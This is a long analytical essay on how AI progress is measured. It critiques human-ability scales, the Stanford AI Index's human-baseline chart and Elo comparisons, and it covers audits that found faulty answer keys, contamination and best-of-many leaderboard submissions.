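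The ratings can also show that a benchmark measures something its makers didn't intend. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge and metacognition. A low score could therefore come from a lack of knowledge as well as from poor reasoning.

The study covered 15 language models and 63 tasks. Given only the demands of a question, a statistical model predicted whether a language model would answer it correctly. It did better than rival methods that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data. Its predictions for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were right about 88% of the time. If a language model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time, so the 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often these two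 models answered correctly. The advantage over rival methods on new tasks is stronger evidence that the scales describe something real.

The method depends on the language model that rates the questions, and that model could misrate questions beyond its ability. The method has also been applied mostly to questions with short, checkable answers. Good predictions on those questions do not show that the same 18 scales would predict success on a month-long project.

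### Humans as the yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues say they use human psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent more than a century devising tests for people, so AI researchers have existing work to build on. Jobs and schools are designed around human abilities, so a statement that AI matches most adults at a skill is easier for policymakers to use than a benchmark percentage.

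The OECD adds that human abilities are fairly fixed, so a scale based on them will stay stable while AI changes. This is broadly right, since even the Flynn effect was very slow compared with AI progress. But a scale that ends at human level can't measure progress beyond it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2025, so the scale can't record the improvement shown by GPT-6 Astra, which has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

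Lists of human abilities can also leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that others generate images directly. The OECD distinguishes between performing human tasks faster or more accurately and doing things no human can do, and may extend its scales to include the latter. A list without such abilities can still be used to judge whether AI matches people, but it leaves important gaps in an account of what AI can do.

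A more serious objection is that the same test may measure different things in people and machines. In a reading test, for example, people have to recognise letters by sight before they can understand the text, whereas a language model receives the text directly, already divided into short chunks. Burnell and colleagues call this an easier version of reading in one sense. But it can also create problems that people don't have, such as difficulty spelling the words in those chunks. A comprehension score is some evidence of understanding in both cases, but for people it is also evidence of good eyesight and fluent letter recognition.

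Memory tests have the same problem. People can hold only a few items in mind, so we can learn about their memory from how many digits they can repeat. A language model can copy digits that are still in its context. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, but that result does not support the same conclusions about its reasoning as it would about a person's.

Even the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory may not suit machines, because they are based on which test scores correlate in people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models pattern puzzles, and the results suggest that scores can group differently in machines. The creator of Turn Bench doubts that "cognitive abilities" is the right term for what language models have, but accepts that they behave in ways people would attribute to such abilities in a human.

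Researchers can still compare people and AI systems directly on a particular task. If a representative sample of adults and an AI system plan the same trip under the same conditions, the result shows who planned it better, however they did it. The comparison becomes less reliable when someone uses that result to infer a general faculty of planning and expects the system to plan well elsewhere. For people, decades of research link such test scores to performance in school and at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish the corresponding links between their ten faculties and AI systems' performance in the real world. The general scales have predicted success on unfamiliar questions, which is limited evidence of such a link. The OECD's levels and the AGI score could be tested in a similar way if their makers rated enough systems and then checked whether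 the ratings predicted performance on tasks not used to produce them.

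## The Stanford AI Index as a yearly record of many fields

The AGI score and the OECD's indicators have not yet produced enough repeated ratings to show a trend. The Stanford AI Index, by contrast, has come out nine times since 2017, missing only 2020, and it collects results from dozens of benchmarks along with figures on research, money, law and public opinion. Some of these series are good evidence of progress in AI, but others measure something else or become misleading when converted to a shared scale.

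### From four parts to nine chapters

The Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that started in 2014 and convenes a panel of experts about every five years to assess the field. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divides the first edition into four parts:

- Volume of activity covers how much is going on, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups.
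- Technical performance covers how good AI systems are at tasks such as understanding images and proving theorems.
- Derivative measures relate one trend to another.
- The part on human performance lists areas where AI has approached or passed people, and explains why such comparisons are difficult.

Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) kept this structure. The 2019 edition then tripled the number of data sets.

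The first edition warned that researchers often define tasks narrowly to make progress, and that a system with superb results on one task may do far worse if the task changes slightly. In its example, a person who can read Chinese characters probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and can recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant. In 2017, each of these abilities would have needed a different AI system. A single language model can now do most of them, so the example is out of date, but the warning still applies to other tasks.

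The derivative measures included an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index", which averaged academic papers, enrolment in AI courses and venture capital after rescaling each series to a common starting point. It measured activity in the field, so a doubling of investment would have raised it even if no AI system had improved. Its successor, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, compares 36 countries. Users can change the weights and see how a country's rank depends on them. The tool can help a government compare its country's AI research and investment with those of its neighbours, but a country's rank does not show how capable AI systems are.

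In 2019 Stanford hosted a workshop on measuring AI. Saurabh Mishra, Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault summarised it the next year in *Measurement in AI Policy*, which identified six open problems. These included defining AI, separating the causes of technical progress, and measuring AI's effects on the economy and society.

The definition problem still affects the Index. To count AI patents, for example, the Stanford HAI team searches titles and abstracts for AI-related terms and uses patent offices' classification codes. With a longer list of terms, the team would count more of the same inventions as AI patents.

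The 2026 edition has nine chapters: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

### Counts of activity and measures of performance

Most of the AI Index's nine chapters mainly cover how much people invest in AI, study it, use it or worry about it. These figures are useful, but a rise in one of them can have several explanations.

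| Type of figure | Example from the 2026 edition | What could explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% | More capable models, or training aimed at such questions |
| Money | Corporate investment in AI rose 130% to $581.7 billion | Higher expectations, higher costs or a few very large deals |
| Events | Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 | More harm per use, more use or better reporting |
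| Survey answers | Optimism about AI's benefits rose from 52% to 59% | Better products, or different news coverage |

Counts are ratio scales, so it makes sense to write that recorded incidents rose by 55%, but this does not mean that AI became 55% more dangerous.

A count can also leave out much of what a reader assumes it includes. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. She adds that the Chinese figure probably understates the country's AI spending, because the government also invests through state-backed funds. By one estimate, those funds put $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

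Activity and performance can move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, while the best benchmark scores rose. Someone who measured progress by the number of models would have concluded that the field was slowing.

### Where the numbers come from

A small research team at Stanford writes the Index, under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. Outside organisations provide much of the data. For instance, LinkedIn supplies figures on skills and hiring, and Epoch AI data on models. Some committee members work for companies that make AI models, including Anthropic and Google. Their jobs don't show that anyone has influenced the results, but they are relevant to the report's claim to be independent.

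The AI Index team runs few of the tests itself. It takes benchmark scores from public leaderboards and from companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements, and assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. Yet the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), describes independent tests in which models did worse than their developers had reported. It also says that differences in prompting make comparisons between models unreliable.

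Some scores in the AI Index are easier to compare than others. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the Index's main ranking includes only models that ran with the same supporting software, so differences in score come mostly from the models. A score from a product announcement may also reflect special prompts or several attempts at each question.

Some figures also differ within the 2026 publications. The best score for reading clocks is 50.1% in one place and 50.6% in another, and the share of people in the United Arab Emirates who use generative AI is 64% in the report but 54% in Lynch's summary. The clock-reading difference hardly matters, but the ten-point difference in AI use is large enough to check before quoting either figure.

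### Eleven benchmarks on one axis

The Index's best-known chart puts many benchmarks on one axis so that readers can see when AI passed people at each of them. The 2026 version has eleven lines, which cover image classification, reading comprehension, mathematics, science questions, computer use and more. For each year, the team takes the best model's score and divides it by a human baseline:

value on the chart = 100 × best score / human baseline

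According to Stanford HAI's guide to the chart, a value of 105% means a model performs 5% better than the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the best score in 2025 was 93% and the human baseline was 81.2%, so the value is about 115%.

No model can score more than 100%, so the highest value each line can reach is 100 divided by the human baseline. This ceiling is highest on the benchmarks where people scored lowest. The following ceilings are based on the usual baselines for five of the benchmarks.

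| Benchmark | Human baseline | Who the humans were | Ceiling on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming objects in photos, with five guesses) | 94.9% | One researcher | 105% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 90% | One Olympiad gold medallist | 111% |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 88.6% | The best results among college seniors | 113% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81.2% | Experts who checked the questions | 123% |
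| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 72.35% | Computer science students | 138% |

If AI systems got perfect scores on all five tests, the chart would show them as 5% better than people at recognising images and 38% better at using computers. The gap between those two figures would come entirely from how well people did on each test. The chapter mentions a more extreme case that is not on the chart, LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. Human experts scored only 53.7% on it with a 15-minute limit, so a perfect score would be 186% of theirs. A longer time limit would probably have lowered that percentage without any change to the AI systems.

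The shared axis also makes some large improvements look small. Suppose a model names 99% of ImageNet photos correctly. Its value on the chart is 104, barely above the human line. But it gets 1% of the photos wrong, while the human annotator got 5.1% wrong, about five times as many. Someone who needs to sort a million photos would care more about that ratio than the four points on the chart.

The bottom of the axis has a similar problem. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%, which the chart would show as 31% of the human baseline. On OSWorld, where a system has to carry out a task, random behaviour would score close to zero. A value of 31 could therefore mean no ability on GPQA but considerable ability on OSWorld. Subtracting the guessing score from both the system and human scores before comparing them would raise GPQA's 2025 value from 115 to 121.

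#### Who the humans were

The ImageNet baseline comes from Andrej Karpathy, then a Stanford doctoral student, who labelled 1,500 photos after practising on others. A second person labelled 258 photos and got 12% wrong. With that person as the baseline, a perfect score would be about 114% of the human score instead of 105%, and AI would have passed "human performance" earlier.

The baseline for MATH comes from 20 problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of them, and a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved eight. A score of 18 out of 20 has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. The medallist's score is also much higher than most people would achieve, so a value of 100 on this line is far more impressive than on a line whose baseline comes from average adults.

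The baseline for GPQA Diamond has a different weakness. The benchmark's designers chose its questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, which raises the experts' score. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7%. Measured against that score, the 2025 model's value would be 133 instead of 115.

Whether AI has passed people on MMMU depends on which human score it is compared with. Stanford HAI compares the leading model's 88.2% with the best human result, 88.6%, and concludes that the model was still slightly behind. The published MMMU results also include a middle score for the students, 82.6%, and the model scored about 7% higher than that.

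Each of these baselines is a legitimate reference point, and it is useful to know, for example, that a model beats the experts who checked a set of science questions. But the chart represents one researcher, a champion mathematician, college seniors and computer science students with the same horizontal line, labelled "human baseline". The chart can show roughly when systems passed a particular group on a particular test, but not that AI is further ahead of people in one field than in another.

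The AI side of the comparison may also mix results from different models, because each line uses the year's best model for that benchmark. All eleven lines could be above 100 without any single model having beaten the human baselines on all eleven tests.

#### The missing baseline for SWE-bench

The steepest recent rise is in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result. Stanford HAI reports that performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

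Raw scores were much lower. The same edition gives the top score in February 2026 as 76.8%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. The best models were therefore still failing about a fifth of the tasks.

The appendix on technical performance does not give the human baseline, but if a score between 76.8% and 80.9% is 95% to 100% of the baseline, the baseline must be between about 77% and 85%.

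It is hard to see where such a figure would come from. Every task is based on a problem that a human programmer had already fixed, and the programmer's solution passes the tests, so by that standard the human score is 100%. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides another possible reference point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain some of these projects to review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted, and they accepted only 68%. But they were judging the quality of the code as well as whether it worked, so that figure is not comparable with a score from automatic tests.

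| Assumed human baseline | Value for a raw score of 76.8% | Value for a raw score of 80.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the original solutions pass the tests) | 77 | 81 |
| 80% (worked out backward) | 96 | 101 |
| 68% (maintainers' approval) | 113 | 119 |

Depending on the baseline, the same models are well below human level, about equal to it or clearly above it.

The starting point for the rise is also doubtful. A human baseline can't exceed 100%, so 60% of the baseline is a raw score of 60% at most. Yet the 2025 edition had reported a top score of 71.7% for 2024. That was the score of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but didn't release until April 2025. With a baseline of about 80%, the 2026 chart's figure for 2024 would be a raw score of about 48%, close to the 49% that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The team may therefore have decided not to count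 o3 as a 2024 model. The rise to 80.9% is about 32 points if it starts from 49%, but about nine if it starts from 71.7%.

The qualification about the human baseline was also easy to leave out when reporting the results. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reported that performance on SWE-bench Verified had gone from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, without mentioning a baseline. A reader would naturally conclude that AI could solve almost every task. Publishing the raw scores and the baseline beside the chart would prevent this misunderstanding.

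### Elo scores and the gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That percentage comes from the Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess.

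A model gains rating points when it wins and loses them when it is beaten, and an unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the higher-rated model's lead in points. The formula gives 50% for a lead of zero and about 91%, or ten wins for every loss, for a lead of 400 points. Ties count as half a win.

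The top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The lead was 39 points, or 2.7%. According to the rating formula, voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons between the two.

Only one of these two numbers, the 56%, has a clear meaning. Elo ratings have no natural zero, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any predictions. The lead would still be 39 points and the expected win rate 56%, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would increase it to 8.4%. Elo ratings are at best an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius.

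The chapter's other percentage gaps have the same problem. A model is "closed" if its developer keeps its weights private and "open" if anyone can download them.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead as a percentage | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed and best open model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
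| Best closed and best open model, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

The chapter gives the last lead as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing the 49-point lead by the closed model's rating gives the first figure, and dividing it by the open model's rating gives the second. Both figures correspond to the same win rate.

An expected win rate of 56% supports the claim that Arena voters found the two models close overall, but it does not show that the models were close on difficult work. Suppose voters see no real difference between the answers to 88% of prompts and split their votes evenly, while the American model wins on all of the other 12%, which are the hardest. Its overall win rate would be 44% + 12% = 56%. People who ask the hardest questions would notice the difference every time, even if people who mostly ask easy ones hardly noticed it.

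Other benchmarks in the same edition suggest that the size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 led a test of reading long financial documents, and MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, however, all of the top 15 entries used American models. This is weak evidence of a gap, since some Chinese models may not have been tested on them, but "effectively closed" is still too broad a conclusion to draw from one popularity ranking.

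Ratings are also relative to the other models on the site, so they don't measure progress the way a fixed set of questions does. If every new model improved by the same amount, the differences among them would not change. Votes comparing them with older models would show that the new ones were better, but only at producing answers that voters prefer. According to the chapter, these preferences may not match correctness, and companies can tailor models to the site. For someone choosing a chatbot, other users' votes are still useful evidence, perhaps more useful than an exam score.

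### Tests that stop separating models

The 2026 AI Index's main finding about benchmarks is that models outgrow them faster than before, with tests designed to be difficult for years now saturating within months. The best score on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a system can carry out technical tasks by typing commands, rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year. On MathArena, a collection of recent competition problems, the best score rose from about 83% to 97% between November and December 2025.

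However, the chapter sometimes conflates rapid improvement with saturation. Its leading example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the best score rose by 30 points to 38.3%. That left plenty of room to tell models apart. MathArena and MMLU-Pro were much closer to saturation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 15 leading models all scored between 87% and 91.2%.

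Some of the professional tests show a third pattern, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. On TaxEval, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, the top 15 models scored between 74.2% and 77.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5%, and GPT-5.2, released more than a year later, scored 75.8%. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the test provides almost no evidence that the newer model was better at tax.

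There are at least two explanations. Models may have improved very little at tax that year, or they may already have been answering most of the fair questions correctly, while the other questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked. We can't tell which is right from the scores alone, but a tax specialist could by reading the questions that all 15 models got wrong.

An annual publication also falls behind quickly. The 2026 edition came out in April with scores from early that year. It describes the hardest tier of FrontierMath as designed to stay difficult, and reports that the best model solved 31.3% of the problems. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%. The published figure is still a correct record of early 2026, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the year.

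### Winning at mathematics and misreading clocks

The 2026 edition reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It solved five of the six problems within the normal time limit, working in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google's systems needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and took days to earn a silver medal.

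The best model on ClockBench, a test with 720 questions about 180 clock designs, read 50.6% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

The medal and the best clock score in this contrast belong to different systems, Gemini Deep Think and GPT-5.4. The results of a single model give stronger evidence of a jagged profile. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena's voter ratings of general-purpose assistants in March 2026, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly, among the lowest scores on a task that many children can do.

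To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart, judge their angles and convert the angles into a time, and an early mistake spoils the later steps. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models became better at familiar designs but still failed on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. The first edition of the Index had warned in 2017 that slight changes to a task could cause failures like those on the altered clocks.

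The phrase "cannot reliably tell time" in the report's main findings is broader than the evidence, which comes from ClockBench, a test of whether a model can read a picture of an analogue clock. A model that fails ClockBench may still be able to work out how long it is from 9:40 to 11:15, and a model on a phone can get the time from the phone's clock. The weakness would matter more for a robot that had to read dials in an old factory.

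We also can't say how much better AI is at mathematics than at reading clocks, because Olympiad points and correctly read clocks have no common unit. It is safer to compare which task is harder. Nearly all adults find reading a clock easier than winning an Olympiad medal, but the AI systems of early 2026 found reading a clock harder.

The weakness may not have been permanent. GPT-5.2 had scored 15% on ClockBench, less than a third of GPT-5.4's score. The clock results are best read as evidence of uneven progress at a particular date, and only repeated testing could show whether later models still had the problem.

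### Benchmarks that join and leave the record

A yearly record is easiest to interpret if it measures the same things each time. Statisticians occasionally need to change the basket of goods in a consumer price index, and they have methods for linking the old basket to the new one. The AI Index changes its benchmarks much more freely.

The technical chapter of the 2017 edition covered recognising objects in images, answering questions about pictures, analysing sentence structure, translating news, answering questions about a text, recognising speech, proving theorems and solving logic problems. The 2026 chapter has no separate benchmark for sentence structure, translation or speech recognition. It instead includes tests of building web applications, operating a computer, analysing companies' finances and controlling robots. ImageNet and a few other old benchmarks still appear as lines on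 the human-baseline chart.

Many of the changes are sensible. Tests of computer use would have been pointless in 2017, when no system could have made a serious attempt at them. A record that was still mostly about sentence structure would leave out the main developments in AI.

But the Index can make progress look faster by dropping benchmarks on which progress has slowed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the steering committee says the team looked at about 50 benchmarks for that year's edition and included just over 20. Progress on most of them had been minimal, so the team left some out. On ImageNet, for example, the best accuracy with a single guess was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

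An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose an index includes three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First year | Second year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The average gain is 12 points. If the team drops A because little is happening there, the average gain rises to 17.5 points, although no system has changed.

Adding new benchmarks can have the opposite effect. Suppose the team also replaces A with a harder benchmark, D, on which the best model scores 10. The average score falls from 56.7 in the first year to 41.7, even though the models improved on every original test. Stanford HAI avoids this mistake by not averaging the benchmarks, but readers can still make it informally when they compare their general impressions of two editions.

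When designers replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has ten possible answers per question instead of four, models typically scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower. Joining the two sets of scores into one line would show a decline in ability that never happened. The new test also distinguished models better. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

Comparisons over time are safest when they use the same benchmark, the same scoring rule and similar test conditions. When the Index drops a benchmark, the series should end there unless a group of models has taken both the old and the new tests. Those models' results can be used to link the two tests statistically, though the Index does not do this. The Index supports statements such as "the best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%". It provides much weaker support for the claim that AI improved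 more in 2025 than in 2019, because the evidence for those years comes largely from different tests.

### Whether the Index lacks a human comparison

One chart in the Index shows eleven benchmarks beside a human baseline, and the technical chapter gives human scores for several others. For example, people score 92% on GAIA, a test of the skills a general assistant needs, while the best AI score in 2025 was 74.5%. The OECD's complaint that the Index does not compare AI with human abilities is therefore wrong if taken literally.

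The complaint is fairer if it means that the Index has no systematic list of human abilities. The OECD started with such a list, whereas the chart's makers started with popular benchmarks that had a human score. The chart therefore covers language, vision, knowledge and problem solving, but not social interaction, creativity or handling objects. An important ability can be missing because nobody has made a well-known test for it.

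The human baselines add to this problem. Like the OECD's scales, they are based on different groups of people, and the chart does not label those groups. Stanford HAI could fix part of this by stating who the people were, how many took part and how much time they had. For a policymaker who wants to know whether AI can do what most adults can, that information would be more useful than a twelfth line on the chart.

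## What audits of benchmarks have found

The AI Index relies on benchmarks that other people wrote. Several research groups have checked such benchmarks by rechecking the answers, writing new questions or tracing how companies use leaderboards, and they found faults in nearly every one they examined. A fault that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking, but one that affects only some can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

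### Faulty questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and graders that reject correct answers. The maths benchmark GSM8K has all of these faults. In one question, the correct total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars is $7, but the automatic grader marked "$7.00" as wrong. Another question asks what a $20,000 car is worth after losing value at a constant rate of 21% a year for three years. The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price each year and gets $7,400, while subtracting 21% of the remaining value each year gives about $9,861.

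Few people have time to read all 14,000 questions in a benchmark like MMLU, so Truong and colleagues used statistics to choose which questions to read. They collected answers from 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right. A question that strong models miss and weak ones answer correctly breaks this pattern. The researchers ranked the questions by how badly they broke it, and reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, checked the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark.

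Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) wrongly presents the results as the share of invalid questions in each benchmark, ranging from 2% for high school maths in MMLU to 42% for GSM8K. Its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty. The numbers on the chart are not percentages, because each of the 50 questions counts for 2%, which makes values of 9%, 23% and 31% impossible. Truong and colleagues printed the number of faulty questions beside each bar, as Stanford AI Lab confirms in its summary, and their highest result was 42 out of 50, or 84%. The AI Index team evidently copied the counts and added percent signs.

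| Benchmark | Questions | Faulty among the 50 checked | Share of the 50 | Minimum share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school maths | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
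| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

The last column is a minimum because the unchecked questions may also contain faults. GSM8K allows a better estimate. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of its 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, about 10% in total. They also had people inspect the first 100 questions along with the models' graded answers. About 30 had a fault, 28 of them in the grading. The error rate of GSM8K therefore depends heavily on whether the grader counts as part of the benchmark.

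Stanford's own publicity added to the confusion. Stanford University (2025) quotes Truong as saying that more than eight in ten flagged questions had flaws. That is true of GSM8K, but across all nine benchmarks, 147 of 450 flagged questions had flaws, or about a third. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but the study covered nine benchmarks, and the 5% was a rough figure for the questions in GSM8K.

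The method can flag a sound question for testing a different skill from the rest, which is one reason people have to check the results. It can also miss a wrong answer key if every model is marked wrong on the question, because that leaves no pattern to detect.

A few faults in a benchmark can greatly change how models rank when their scores are close. When the earlier reviewers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest among the models they compared.

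### When the model is right and the key is wrong

On very hard problems, a model's answer may be right where the answer key is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished problems, each of which a leading specialist could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched the model's. The specialists may have known the model's answers when they corrected their own, but the answers were numbers that would be hard to guess or reach by accident.

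*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of six physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined 308 errors and attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
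| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47% → 79% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 27% → 90% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13% → 95% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83% → 92% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32% → 88% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61% → 87% |

Some of the grading errors were elementary. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope around three balls as P/(3√6), while PHYBench's answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave no marks.

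The size of the gains warrants more caution. On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt. They did not look for questions on which a model had been marked correct for matching a wrong answer key, so the audit was far more likely to raise scores than to lower them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they discarded 86 of 202 questions. The model had been getting about 95 right, which is already 82% of the remaining 116. The rise to 79% therefore depends on the experts being right that those 86 questions were faulty. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the experts repaired 29 questions, discarded only one and used the same grader before and after.

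Ansari and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the three models stayed the same on four of the six benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol moved into first place on the other two, PHYBench and UGPhysics. This may be partly because the reviewed questions were the ones it had failed.

Once a benchmark's faults are removed, the mistakes models still make are more informative. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol got the physics right and correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

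### Contamination

Contamination is harder to prove than errors in an answer key, because developers seldom publish their training data. Researchers who have the data can search it for passages from the test. Others can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns the exact wording an unusually high probability. Neither check shows how much contamination has raised the score. Researchers estimate that by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

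In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI tested models on about 1,200 new problems similar to those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but most of the leading models scored about the same. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. An eight-point gap is enough to reorder models near the top of a ranking, but it is small compared with the overall rise on GSM8K, from about 55% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2023.

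The effect could be larger on other tests. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether a model has already seen the software projects used in the test. Critics also suggested that Meta had trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark questions, though Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this.

Unpublished questions reduce this risk but don't remove it. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve them, so the answers could have leaked. When Chandra and colleagues tested the models without web access, GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems either way. Since many of the problems require formulas from research papers, Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Memorising the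 literature is closer to ordinary learning than to contamination, because a physicist who knows the formulas still has to work out the answer.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also improve its position on a leaderboard by making many attempts and publishing only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million comparisons between 243 models from 42 providers on the Arena, the voting website. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants, including 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

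A company that submits many versions of a model and uses only the highest rating gains an advantage from luck alone. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, they received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies, the highest rating would on average be about 22 points above the model's true rating. In March 2026, the best models from the four leading companies were within 22 points of each other.

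Singh and colleagues estimated larger gains in a simulation, but they describe them inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation among the variants. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model.

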